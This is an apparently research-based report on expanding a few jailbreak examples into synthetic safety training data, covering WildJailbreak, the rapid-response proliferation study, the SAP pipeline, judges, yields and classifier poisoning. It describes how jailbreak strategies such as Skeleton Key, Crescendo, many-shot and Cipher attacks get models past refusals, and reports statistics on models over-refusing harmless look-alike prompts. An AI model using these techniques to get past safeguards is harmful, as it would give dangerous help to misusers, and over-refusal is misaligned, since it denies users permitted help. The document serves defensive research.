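# Expanding a Few Jailbreak Examples into Synthetic Training Data, and How Many Prompts Pass the Checks

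## How a few jailbreak examples become a training set

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model do what it was trained to refuse for safety reasons. Companies train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons, and people have shared ways around those refusals since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Companies respond partly by adding training data. A developer with only a few examples of jailbreaks uses another language model to write hundreds or thousands of variants, discards the unusable ones and trains on the rest.

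In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) defined a jailbreak attack in terms of two prompts. The first, P, asks for something the model has learned to refuse. The attacker instead submits a modified prompt, P′, hoping for an on-topic answer to P. On its own, P is a plain request, which some papers call "vanilla". *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) lists role-play, hypothetical scenarios and instructions to override earlier ones as examples of the wrapping that turns P into P′. The wrapping can also be an encoding that hides the words. Because the request and the wrapping are separate, a generator can keep either one and change the other.

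### Why plain requests leave gaps

Wei and colleagues gave two reasons why training a model to refuse a collection of harmful requests fails against jailbreaks. The first, which they called competing objectives, is that a model is trained to follow instructions and continue text plausibly as well as to refuse, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. The second is mismatched generalization. General training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand an encoded request without having learned to refuse it. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (2025), which proposes writing jailbreak-like prompts before attackers do, describes this second problem as a difference in distribution between jailbreak texts and the safety training corpus.

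In *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and two other universities measured the gap. They built a synthetic safety dataset, WildJailbreak, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on general instruction data plus different parts of WildJailbreak. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack prompts that draw a harmful response. DAN is a family of role-play jailbreaks that people wrote by hand and shared online.

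| Safety data added | ASR, plain requests | ASR, jailbreaks from the same pipeline | ASR, DAN jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% |
| Plain requests only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% |
| Jailbreaks only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% |
| Both | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% |

Training on plain harmful requests almost ended compliance with them but left most of the jailbreaks working. Training only on jailbreaks left a smaller gap, with the model still answering a fifth of the plain harmful requests. The 1.7% figure somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the test jailbreaks came from the same pipeline as the training data. The DAN column is probably a better guide to jailbreaks from other sources. The model is also small and old, so the direction of these results should carry over to current systems better than their size.

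Training a model against one kind of jailbreak does not protect it against the others. Anthropic's Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried in 2023, but for each of their 32 hand-picked harmful requests, at least one of the 28 attacks they ran succeeded.

### Why real examples are scarce

Old jailbreaks are easy to find, but developers lack examples that beat a system they have just hardened. *WildTeaming at Scale* collected nearly 17,000 adversarial prompts from public chat logs. By contrast, Anthropic reported in 2026 that more than 1,700 hours of attacks on its newest safeguards, 198,000 attempts in all, turned up one high-risk vulnerability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has found universal jailbreaks (techniques that work across many kinds of harmful request) in every system it examined. But according to AISI's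 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, experts needed 40 times as long to find biological-misuse jailbreaks in one model as in another released six months earlier.

When a new jailbreak surfaces, the defender may have one example of it and little time to respond. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) sets a target of days to weeks for reinforcing its defences. A single jailbreak technique recently prompted US export controls on the company's models. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases", but this figure covers only that technique.

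### From seeds to candidates

Developers start with a few original jailbreaks, called seeds, and make variants of them. Seeds come from bug bounties, monitoring of live traffic and public forums. A seed can be a whole prompt or just a one-sentence description of a tactic. *WildTeaming at Scale*, for example, identified 35 tactics by manually reviewing about 200 user-written prompts, then used GPT-4 to continue the search.

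A generator model then turns the seeds into unchecked prompts, called candidates. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, named one way of doing this jailbreak proliferation. The generator keeps the strategy of an observed jailbreak and applies it to other harmful requests. They distinguish this from automated red-teaming, in which a model searches for new kinds of attack, and treat it as ordinary data augmentation, like adding rotated copies of photographs to an image dataset. WildJailbreak instead started with a large stock of plain requests, and a model rewrote each one using several tactics drawn at random. *Forewarned is Forearmed* also trains the generator to place requests inside harmless-looking scenarios, then trains further versions of it to make the results more varied.

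### Four ways a candidate fails

Some candidates are not jailbreaks at all, because the generator refused. Most available generators are safety-trained models, and a refusal ends up in the output file where the prompt should be. Developers usually look for these with a list of refusal phrases or a small classifier. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on a safety classifier for Polish text, records 12 refusals filtered out of a batch that ended with 272 prompts. A provider's content filter can also stop a request before the generator writes anything. A blocked request leaves no candidate behind, so a project that counts only candidates will look more productive than it was. (Some laboratories avoid both problems with a helpful-only model, one trained to be helpful but not to refuse, which they keep in-house.)

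Lost or softened intent is harder to spot. When the generator disguises a request, it may drop the harmful part or weaken it until a truthful answer would hurt nobody, and the result can still read like a good jailbreak. The usual check uses a judge, a model that scores prompts or responses. The judge assesses whether the candidate has the same intent as the plain request it came from and whether it is still risky.

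A candidate prompt can keep its intent and still fail to get a harmful answer. To check, the developer sends it to a target model and has a judge score the response. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) took 5,000 jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, drew 64 responses to each from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had three judges vote on every response. They found that 2,607 prompts never drew a harmful answer. Another 5 always did, which left no safe answer to train on, and the remaining 2,388 (48%) were usable. WildJailbreak's makers had already filtered its prompts for intent and risk, so passing those filters is weak evidence that a prompt will work on a particular model.

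Some working prompts succeed much less often than others. In the easier half of the 2,388 prompts, 39% succeeded exactly once in 64 tries, and a developer who sampled only one response per prompt would have discarded nearly all of those. Testing this thoroughly required 320,000 responses for one small model, and three judges read each one.

The last failure is repetition. Generators often reuse the same phrasings, and a model learns little more from a thousand near-copies than from one. The standard remedy is to compute a similarity score for pairs of prompts and drop one of any pair above a threshold. A word-based score such as TF-IDF, which gives rare words more weight than common ones, detects shared vocabulary. A score based on sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that a model produces to represent a text's meaning) also detects paraphrases. *WildTeaming at Scale* used embeddings to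 merge tactics, and compared their definitions instead of their names because GPT-4 had given the same tactic very different names.

An accepted prompt is a candidate that passes every check the project applies, and not every project applies all four. Someone training a classifier can reasonably skip the trial on a target model, because an attack that fails today still has the features the classifier needs to recognise.

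### Answers, labels and harmless look-alikes

An accepted prompt needs only a harmful or harmless label if it will train a classifier, but it needs a response to imitate if it will train a model to refuse. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) draws these refusals at random from 20 templates so that the model does not learn only one wording. WildJailbreak reuses the refusal written for the plain request behind each jailbreak. Gupta and colleagues used one of the safe answers among the 64 they had already sampled from the target model. When the aim is something other than a bare refusal, *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) shows the model that writes the response both the jailbreak and the plain request, so the disguise cannot mislead it. That project also discards examples in which the written safety analysis contradicts its own verdict.

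The dataset then needs harmless prompts, especially ones that look like jailbreaks. Without them, the model learns to refuse prompts because of their jailbreak-like format, even when the request is harmless. Gupta and colleagues trained two small Llama models on hard jailbreaks alone, and refusal of harmless prompts in jailbreak format rose from 14–22% to 74–94%. Refusal of ordinary harmless prompts rose from about 5% to 32–55%. The jailbreaks caused this over-refusal, since a matched run on harmless data produced little of it. Adding one harmless look-alike for each jailbreak reduced refusal of the look-alikes to 30–51% on the larger model and 52–72% on the smaller, but the attack success rate rose by 2 to 6 percentage points.

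The 2024 WildJailbreak experiments had a much better result. The model trained on harmful prompts alone refused 54.4% of the harmless look-alikes, while the one trained on the full mixture refused 1.6%. Scale may explain part of the difference between the two studies. The WildJailbreak mixture held 50,000 prompts of each type among 300,000 general examples, while Gupta and colleagues used roughly 1,200 jailbreaks and 1,200 look-alikes on models that had already had safety training.

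### Teaching the model or training a classifier

Developers use the finished data in two ways. One is safety fine-tuning, which trains the model further on harmful requests paired with safe responses so that it refuses the jailbreak on its own. *On-Policy Consistency Training* describes the goal as getting the model to answer a request wrapped in a jailbreak exactly as it would answer the plain request. The other use is training an input classifier, a separate model that reads each prompt and decides whether to block it before the main model answers.

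The classifier suits an emergency better because the developer can retrain and replace it without touching the main model, and can adjust how readily it blocks. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier on proliferated jailbreaks and harmless user prompts, then set its blocking threshold so that the system refused as many prompts as it had before. Anthropic has a similar plan for newly found jailbreaks, which is to generate synthetic jailbreaks that resemble them and train a new classifier on the synthetic ones.

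If a classifier is less capable than the model it guards, an attacker can write in a code that the model can decode but the classifier cannot, as Wei and colleagues pointed out in 2023. Fine-tuning the model avoids that mismatch but risks changing how the model behaves on everything else.

The developer must test on attacks that were not in the training set, and these can differ from the training data to varying degrees. *On-Policy Consistency Training* uses 100 harmful requests for training and a separate 100, wrapped in the same format, for testing. This shows whether the defence extends to new requests in a familiar format. Peng and colleagues also tested altered versions of each strategy, like those an attacker might produce after being blocked, and measured how often the model refused harmless prompts. A strategy unrelated to any seed example would be an even harder test.

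### Yield

The yield of this kind of pipeline is the number of accepted prompts divided by the number of candidates generated. Each check also has its own yield, which is the share of prompts that pass out of those that reach it.

Wei and colleagues used the spring 2023 version of GPT-4 to expand 32 hand-picked harmful requests into a larger test set. In each of 25 calls, they showed it the 32 requests in a new order and asked for 20 more, which produced 500 candidates. Removing near-duplicates left 338, a yield of 68%. They then dropped every request that GPT-4 or Claude v1.3 would answer without a jailbreak, because they reasoned that such a request was not clearly forbidden. That left 317, which is 94% of the 338 and 63% of the original 500. These yields don't show how often a current generator produces a working jailbreak, because they come from an older model and the candidates were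 plain harmful requests with no jailbreak around them.

Nearly nine in ten of the rejected requests were duplicates, but that share depends on the similarity threshold. The team set a strict one, counting two requests as duplicates if their TF-IDF similarity exceeded 0.3, on a scale where 1 means the same words in the same proportions. At a threshold of 0.5, some of the 162 discarded requests might well have stayed, which would have raised the yield with no change in what GPT-4 wrote.

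## A thousand variants from one example in the rapid-response study

In their November 2024 study, Peng and colleagues asked a model for 1,000 variants of each jailbreak strategy they had observed. They describe no duplicate check like the one Wei and colleagues ran, and no other filter. The defence worked well even though they seem to have trained on nearly everything the model wrote.

Peng and colleagues doubted that fixed defences would hold. Attackers had publicly broken even some of the strongest within hours of release, and a decade of research on image recognition had produced little lasting protection against images altered to fool a classifier. The researchers proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each kind soon after it appears, which they called rapid response. They built a benchmark, RapidResponseBench, to measure how well a defence adapts once its developer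 has seen a few successful attacks.

### Attacks, targets and tests

RapidResponseBench uses six published attack strategies, each with a training set and two test sets. The defender sees a few successful examples from the training set. One test set uses the same strategy, and the other uses an altered version of it. Each set covers 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection, and no request appears in more than one set.

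| Strategy | How it works | The altered version |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | An attacking model rewrites a prompt until the target complies | Adds translated words, misspellings and random characters |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a table or program for the target to complete | Hides it in a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | Asks the target to attach warnings to harmful answers instead of refusing | Also dictates how the answer should begin |
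| Many-shot jailbreaking | Fills the prompt with examples of a model complying | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Leads a conversation gradually towards a forbidden subject | Encodes the user's messages |
| Cipher | Writes the request in a simple code | Uses a different code |

Some of the altered versions are probably much harder tests than others. Adding examples to a many-shot prompt leaves it much like the original, whereas switching a Cipher prompt to a new code changes nearly every character.

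The team defended OpenAI's GPT-4o and two small open models, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, all of which are now old. Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter classifier from Meta, screened the inputs to each model. A larger Llama 3 model judged whether an attack had drawn a harmful response. Standard many-shot jailbreaking never got past Llama Guard, so the team modified it until it did. The modified version still never worked on GPT-4o, so the team left that pairing out.

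The benchmark assumes that a developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards but can't stop it while the model is answering, so a defence has to act on the prompt before the model starts to answer. This assumption is realistic where answers stream to the user word by word, or where a person reviews them.

### How the generator worked

The generator was Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. For each attempt, the team gave it one observed jailbreak and a different harmful request. It then worked in two steps:

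1. It briefly summarised the strategy of the example.
2. It wrote a new prompt that applied the same strategy and structure to the new request, and put tags around it so that a script could extract it.

Writing the summary first probably helps, because the model has to describe the wrapping before reusing it. Peng and colleagues did not report a comparison without this step, so its effect is unknown.

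For attacks that span several messages, the generator wrote a whole conversation, including the assistant's replies. When an example exceeded the generator's input limit, a script removed its earliest messages until it fit.

The team ran 1,000 attempts per strategy and spread them evenly over the harmful requests. Even when the defender had seen several examples of a strategy, each attempt used only one, because the team assumed that a real defender could not tell which jailbreaks used the same strategy. This produced about 6,000 jailbreak prompts for Llama and Mistral, including the seeds, and about 5,000 for GPT-4o, which had one fewer strategy. The team added an equal number of harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

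### Five ways to use the variants

In the strongest defence, Guard Fine-tuning, the team trained Llama Guard for a single pass over the jailbreaks and harmless prompts. They used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. They then reset the blocking threshold to keep the refusal rate the same, since a classifier can appear to improve by blocking more of everything.

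The other four defences used the same variants differently:

- **Regex** had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a text-matching pattern for every jailbreak and variant. Claude had five tries at each pattern, and the team kept only patterns that matched the jailbreak and no known harmless prompt. The system blocked any prompt that matched any pattern.
- **Embedding** fitted a simple statistical classifier to sentence embeddings of the prompts.
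- **Guard Few-shot** left Llama Guard unchanged but showed it the five known jailbreaks or variants most similar to the incoming prompt.
- **Defense Prompt** let the prompt through with extra text added at the end. Claude wrote this text in advance and revised it until the target refused the jailbreak but still answered a harmless prompt.

### Results after one example per strategy

With one example of each strategy, Guard Fine-tuning reduced ASR by an average of 99.6% on the same strategies and 93.6% on the altered versions. Out of every 1,000 attacks that previously would have worked, about 4 still did with the same strategies and 64 with the altered versions.

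On the original strategies, Regex came closest to Guard Fine-tuning, reducing the attack success rate more than fifteenfold after one example. It did noticeably worse on the altered versions, as one would expect of a pattern written to match particular text. Embedding also did noticeably worse on them. Guard Few-shot held up better when the attacks changed, and Defense Prompt sometimes did better on the altered attacks than on the originals. A developer who tested only on the original strategies would have little reason to prefer Guard Fine-tuning to Regex, which needs no training.

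All five defences increased refusals of harmless WildChat prompts. Guard Fine-tuning increased them least, and Peng and colleagues judged the increases acceptable. They cautioned that Llama Guard had probably not been trained on WildChat, so some of Guard Fine-tuning's good result may come from the classifier learning what WildChat prompts look like.

WildChat is also an easy test of over-refusal, because most people don't write prompts that resemble jailbreaks. Gupta and colleagues saw refusals rise much more for harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. Peng and colleagues added no such prompts to their training data and did not test on any, so we can't tell from their results whether the classifier would block a novelist's harmless request for a crime scene because it resembles a role-play jailbreak.

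### The number of variants mattered more than the generator

The team then varied the number of attempts per strategy from zero to 1,000, using one observed example of each strategy. For Guard Fine-tuning, average ASR over both kinds of test fell from 12% with no variants to about 1.3% with the full set. ASR roughly halved for Regex and Embedding. Defense Prompt had a lower ASR than Guard Fine-tuning with no variants, but adding variants hardly improved it, and its ASR was higher than Guard Fine-tuning's with the full set.

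All the training sets were the same size. When there were fewer variants, the team repeated the data until it matched the full set, and with no variants the classifier trained on the original examples over and over. The fall from 12% to 1.3% therefore came from the variety of prompts, since the amount of training stayed the same.

We can roughly estimate how much the original examples achieved alone. If both test sets had about the same ASR before any response, the reductions of 99.6% and 93.6% average 96.6%, so a final ASR of 1.3% implies a starting ASR of about 38%. On that estimate, training on repeated copies of a few jailbreaks cut ASR by two-thirds, to 12%, and the variants removed most of the rest. Part of the first drop may come from the harmless prompts, because a classifier that recognises ordinary prompts more confidently can block more suspicious ones at the same overall refusal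 rate.

Generator size had a weaker effect than the number of attempts. The team compared generators from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. Guard Fine-tuning's ASR was about 40% lower with the strongest generator than with the weakest, but some more capable generators did worse than less capable ones, and the other defences gained little. Going from zero to 1,000 attempts reduced ASR about ninefold. For a developer with a fixed budget, these results favour a modest generator and many attempts, at least up to 1,000 per strategy, where the experiment stopped.

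Peng and colleagues suggested that the results may be uneven because the generators differ in how varied their output is, how closely they resemble the model that wrote the original attacks, or how strongly their safety training resists the task. The study ranked the generators by their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge that measures none of these differences.

The resistance matters most for yield. A generator could lead to a better classifier because its jailbreaks are better or because more of its 1,000 attempts are jailbreaks. Publishing the share of usable prompts for each generator would have let readers tell these explanations apart.

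### What happened to the bad variants

The paper's appendix prints several variants that closely follow the original attack. It also reports "many examples where the proliferation model fails to generate something faithful" and prints two, both of which keep the jailbreak format but lose the harmful intent. In the first, the generator was assigned a request for bomb-making instructions and the Skeleton Key strategy. It reproduced the strategy's usual preamble but ended by asking how to build a device that warns a community of an emergency. The second, a Cipher prompt, should have asked how to break into a network but decodes to a muddled question about securing access to it.

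One variant that the appendix presents as faithful was assigned a request about identity theft, but its text asks about encouraging suicide and self-harm. The generator may have carried that subject over from its example. A check that compared each variant with its assigned request would have rejected this prompt, although "harmful" is still the right label for it.

Peng and colleagues don't report what share of their generated prompts they kept, but the size of the training set shows that they discarded very few. They report training on about 6,000 examples for six strategies and about 5,000 for five, which matches 1,000 attempts per strategy. Both totals are rounded and include the original examples, so they might not show a small loss, such as attempts where the generator refused and left nothing to extract, but they would show the effect of a filter that removed a third of the candidates.

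The yield was therefore close to 100%, but this is almost no evidence of quality because the candidates weren't checked. The share that really asked for something harmful is unknown, since "many" could mean a twentieth of them or half. Peng and colleagues also don't describe testing the variants on a target model, so the share that would have worked as attacks is unknown too.

The defence most likely tolerated bad variants because it trained a classifier. The failed Skeleton Key variant still has the preamble that identifies the attack, and labelling it "harmful" teaches the classifier to block that preamble whatever follows it. This is useful against Skeleton Key, since few honest users write such a preamble. It is riskier against PAIR, whose prompts are often framed as requests for fiction, because many honest users ask for stories. If the team had instead trained the main model to refuse,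 a variant with a harmless request would have directly taught it to refuse harmless requests.

The study gives fairly good evidence that a developer in a hurry can train an input classifier on raw variants and block most attacks of the kinds observed. Adding more raw variants helped even though many were bad. The study never compared a filtered set with an unfiltered one, so it gives no evidence that filtering is useless. Perhaps 500 checked variants would have done as well as 1,000 raw ones, or caused fewer wrongful refusals.

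Testing this would take little work. A judge could score the 6,000 variants, and the team could train one classifier on those that passed and another on an equal number drawn at random. The team could then test both on the altered attacks and a set of harmless look-alikes. The training sets should be the same size because filtering also shrinks the dataset, and the study found that fewer distinct variants meant a weaker defence.

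### Rapid response in deployed systems

According to Peng and colleagues, rapid response works only if the developer notices a jailbreak soon after people start using it and each failure does limited harm before the fix arrives. If a single answer could enable a catastrophe, blocking the next attempt comes too late. They thought the method better suited to misuse that needs repeated help over a long period, or to cases where attackers try a jailbreak on minor requests before moving to dangerous ones.

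Anthropic, where some of the team worked, adopted the method for the safeguards it introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It cited the research as an important part of its case that it could fix jailbreaks quickly enough to satisfy its safety policy. Its main concern was people seeking help with biological weapons, which it expected to take dozens of questions over weeks or months. Peng and colleagues thought a quick repair would be useful against this kind of misuse.

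Anthropic also ran its own test, described in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). It took about 16,000 prompts that invited testers had written while attacking an earlier classifier, and divided them into an earlier and a later half. Training on variants of the earlier prompts reduced the attack success rate on the later ones from 11% to 0.53%. This cut of about 95% is close to what Peng and colleagues found for altered attacks. Anthropic's test is better in one respect, because people wrote the later prompts while trying to succeed, so the changes between the halves are ones that real attackers made.

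Peng and colleagues gave the defender a single example of each strategy, while Anthropic could draw on roughly 8,000 prompts in its earlier half. Anthropic does not say how many of those it used as seeds, how many variants it generated or whether it filtered them. Its result supports proliferation as a way to keep up with attackers, but it doesn't show how many variants pass the checks and gives little evidence of how much a single example can help.

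Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, and evaluating it took another one to two hours. Anthropic warned that deploying it could add days, and said such adjustments usually take one to ten days. It expected that highly effective public jailbreaks that worked across its area of concern would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. That forecast depended on finding such jailbreaks quickly as well as fixing them.

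The test also revealed an increase in wrongful blocking that WildChat might have missed. On the biology questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the rate rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic attributed this to the classifier blocking more general biology, and thought that extra harmless biology data would probably help. The questions are far from typical traffic, so the overall effect on users was presumably much smaller, but it could be considerable for a biologist using the model at work.

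A similar drawback appeared in June 2026, after researchers at Amazon found a way past the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier retrained to block the technique also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The company did not say how large the increase was or how it had made the training data, so this is rapid response in the broad sense and may not have involved proliferation. The US lifted its export controls eighteen days after imposing them, but government review took up part of that time, so the interval is a poor guide to how long the training took.

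In both of Anthropic's cases, the extra wrongly blocked prompts were harmless ones close to the subject the classifier covers. A developer who checks only general conversation could easily miss them, but can catch them by testing harmless prompts from the same field, such as biology coursework or ordinary debugging, before deploying the new classifier.

### A rerun with newer models

In a follow-up study, *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the pipeline with newer models. They replaced the old classifier with Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters, and generated the variants with several Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 models. They could not use GPT or Claude models, which refused to write the variants. Peng and colleagues did not depend on such models, because they had an open model that they could run themselves.

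Huang and colleagues covered three of the six original strategies: PAIR, Cipher and Crescendo. They started with 300 seeds for each strategy and made about three variants per seed, giving 3,000 jailbreaks, which they used alongside 3,000 harmless WildChat prompts. They trained the classifier until it was at least 90% accurate on held-out examples of each strategy. The rerun shows that the method still works with current components, but it does not replicate the 2024 finding about learning from one example because it began with 900 seeds.

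The study's figures for harmless prompts are more informative. The normally retrained classifier wrongly flagged between 0.8% and 3.2% of the prompts in four harmless datasets. One of these, XSTest, consists of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Including it makes the check tougher than using WildChat alone, but XSTest questions use alarming words in plain sentences and don't imitate the format of a jailbreak.

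Peng and colleagues warned that attackers who knew how a developer was using rapid response might find ways to exploit it. Huang and colleagues' main finding is that tainting about 1% of the training data can mislead the retrained classifier, making it block harmless prompts or pass harmful ones. In a set of 6,000, that is 60 prompts. Peng and colleagues trained on many times that number of candidates without describing any check on them, which was reasonable because they had made all the seeds themselves. A company that takes its seeds from live traffic has a stronger reason to inspect the variants before training on them.

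## SAP, which fed accepted prompts back as new examples

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried each new prompt on a model, kept only the ones that worked, and gave those to the generator as examples to imitate. They described this pipeline in *Attack Prompt Generation for Red Teaming and Defending Large Language Models* and released the accepted prompts as a series of datasets called SAP (Semi-Automatic Attack Prompts). Peng and colleagues later kept nearly every variant their generator wrote.

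Deng and colleagues wanted to combine hand-written jailbreaks, which worked well but were slow to write, with machine-written attacks, which were quick to produce but mostly weak. Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind had reported in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) that only 3.7% of 500,000 machine-written questions drew an offensive reply from a chatbot. They then reused successful questions as examples, which raised the rate. Deng and colleagues did much the same, but started with hand-written jailbreaks that already worked.

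### How the loop ran

The seeds came from an earlier academic study and from public websites where people posted ChatGPT jailbreaks. Deng and colleagues wrote an explanation of why each seed worked, then repeated four steps:

1. The generator, GPT-3.5 Turbo, received a topic and three examples picked at random, each with its explanation.
2. It wrote a new prompt in the same manner and explained why that prompt should work.
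3. The team sent the new prompt to a target model.
4. GPT-3.5 Turbo, now acting as the judge, rated the harmfulness of the response from 0 to 10. If the score was above 5, the prompt and its explanation joined the pool of examples.

Only the examples change from round to round, while the generator's weights stay the same. The generator picks up the pattern from the examples in its input, which is called in-context learning. Deng and colleagues expected the explanations to improve the new prompts, but they report no run without the explanations, so we don't know how much they helped.

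Step 4 catches several kinds of failure. If the generator refuses or drops the harmful part of the request, the target has nothing harmful to answer, so the score should be low. A prompt that keeps its harmful intent but no longer jailbreaks the target also scores low. The step doesn't catch repetition, and the paper describes no separate check for duplicates.

It also doesn't check the topic, because the judge received the response without the prompt that produced it. A prompt written for the fraud set would pass if it produced a racist rant. The judge could also reject a prompt that worked, since a good phishing email looks like an ordinary email to anyone who doesn't know its purpose.

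### The released sets and their harm scores

The five datasets cover eight topics: fraud, politics, sexual content involving minors, race, religion, suicide, terrorism and violence. The number in each name is the number of prompts per topic, so SAP5 has 40 prompts, SAP10 has 80, SAP20 has 160, SAP30 has 240 and SAP200 has 1,600. *Fortifying Ethical Boundaries in AI* (2024) pooled all five into a set of 2,120 prompts. That is the sum of the five sizes, so the paper evidently removed no duplicates.

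Deng and colleagues compared SAP30 with two older collections. Dual-Use has 51 hand-written attack prompts. BAD+ is an automatically generated collection of more than 120,000 conversation openers, of which they sampled 200. They tested the prompts on four models, all now old. The two Alpaca-LoRA models are small open models trained to follow instructions but without specific safety training. The table shows the average harm score of the responses.

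| Target model | SAP30 | Dual-Use | BAD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.70 | 5.41 | 0.63 |
| text-davinci-003 | 7.18 | 6.35 | 1.87 |
| Alpaca-LoRA 7B | 8.80 | 6.63 | 4.12 |
| Alpaca-LoRA 13B | 8.72 | 6.33 | 3.44 |

SAP30 scored highest on every model, but the comparison favours it because every SAP prompt had already drawn at least one response that this judge scored 6 or higher. The other two collections had not been filtered this way. The paper doesn't name the target model used to build the released sets. If it was GPT-3.5 Turbo, SAP30's score of 8.70 on that model partly reflects the filter. The scores on the other three models are better evidence, and on text-davinci-003 SAP30 leads the hand-written prompts by less than one point.

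BAD+ is a weak baseline because its prompts are short and blunt, and some of its categories, such as flirtation, aren't especially harmful. Still, the result shows that a model imitating good human jailbreaks could write far more effective prompts than the earlier automatic method had.

### The missing count of rejected prompts

Deng and colleagues do not report how many candidates the generator wrote or how many the judge rejected, so the yield of the original run is unknown. Their appendices cover the judge, hardware, training settings, running costs and the order of the examples, but don't include these counts. Neither does the readme of the project's code repository, *SAP*.

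Two experiments in the appendices hint at the pass rate. In one, which tested the judge, the team generated 100 prompts with the automatic filter switched off and picked out 50 harmful responses by hand. So at least half of those prompts must have worked, and the share could be higher because the team needed only 50.

The second experiment tested whether the choice and order of examples mattered. The team took ten sets of three examples from SAP200, arranged each set in all six possible orders and generated a prompt from each arrangement. All 60 prompts scored 6 or higher. The paper doesn't specify whether these were first attempts or whether the team recorded only prompts that had passed the filter. If they were first attempts, the yield was 100%, at least when the examples were themselves accepted prompts.

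The closest figures to a published yield come from a different group, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025). *Be a Multitude to Itself* re-ran SAP as a baseline for its own method, using a slightly later version of GPT-3.5 Turbo as writer, target and judge. The group generated 240 prompts from each of three random sets of seeds, and 54%, 58% and 62% of the prompts worked. These appear to be percentages of all the prompts generated, which would make them yields for the trial on the target model. They are also consistent with the minimum of one half from the original team's 100 prompts.

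The prompts worked less well on other models. In Li and colleagues' tests on seven targets, SAP's success rate averaged 44%, ranging from 32% on Vicuna-13B to 61% on the original Llama-7B. A developer who accepts prompts on one model and trains another can expect many of them to fail against the second model even before training.

### What a score above 5 meant

The judge's instructions specified a whole number from 0 to 10, with higher numbers meaning more harm, but didn't define the individual scores. The standard for a 6 therefore depended on GPT-3.5 Turbo and might differ with another model or a later version of the same one.

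Deng and colleagues chose a threshold of 5 after testing the judge on the 50 harmful responses they had picked by hand and 50 refusals written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. They report a recall of 0.94 and a precision of 1.00 at that threshold, so the judge sorted 97 of the 100 texts correctly. It also did better than Perspective API, a widely used tool for detecting toxic comments.

The paper is unclear about which kind of error the judge made three times. It labels refusals as the positive class, which, taken literally, means the judge classified three refusals as harmful. Such errors let useless prompts into the pool. If the reported recall is actually for the harmful class, the judge missed three harmful responses, and errors of that kind would only have kept some working prompts out of the pool.

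Either way, the test was easy because clearly harmful text looks very different from a stock refusal. The hard cases lie between them, such as a response that lectures the user and then partly complies, or a villain's speech with no usable content. The team probably left most of these out by selecting clearly harmful responses. They also chose the threshold and measured its accuracy on the same 100 texts.

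In a more realistic check, Li and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with human verdicts on 240 outputs from their own method, again setting the judge's threshold at 5. The judge's accuracy was 92%. It caught 92% of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged 6% of the safe ones.

We can use those rates to estimate how many accepted prompts would be ineffective. Suppose 54% of candidates pass, as in the lowest of Li and colleagues' three SAP runs. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 558 would have drawn harmful output. The judge would accept 513 of those, along with 27 of the 442 that failed. About 5% of the accepted prompts would then be ineffective, or 80 in a set the size of SAP200. This estimate is rough because the error rates come from a different method's outputs.

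Whether to raise the threshold depends on which mistake does more harm. Perez and colleagues noted that a lower threshold misses fewer harmful responses but raises more false alarms. In SAP, a false alarm does extra damage because the bad prompt can become an example for later ones. Losing a good prompt does less harm because replacing it takes little time or money. SAP200 cost about $10 in API fees and took 35 hours, or roughly 0.6 cents and 79 seconds per accepted prompt, including rejected attempts.

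That is a reason to set the threshold higher than 5, which would probably have removed relatively few prompts. Of the 60 prompts in the ordering test, requiring a score of at least 7 would have removed 6, and requiring at least 8 would have removed 14. Deng and colleagues didn't try other thresholds in the loop, so there is no evidence on whether a stricter one would have produced better training data. It might only have favoured prompts that draw lurid responses.

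The paper also describes sampling only one response per prompt. This would discard most jailbreaks that work only occasionally, like those Gupta and colleagues found. Sampling two or three responses would have made acceptance depend less on luck.

### One model as writer and judge

GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the prompts and also acted as judge, but it graded the target's responses rather than the prompts themselves, so a prompt couldn't pass merely because the judge was biased toward its style. In Li and colleagues' rerun, the target was also GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the model did grade its own writing.

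The larger problem is that GPT-3.5 Turbo both writes and judges the prompts, so the two steps share blind spots. If the model doesn't detect some kind of harm, it will probably write few prompts aimed at it and will reject the ones that succeed. The accepted examples then steer later rounds towards harms the model already detects. The final scores wouldn't reveal this gap, because the same judge produced them.

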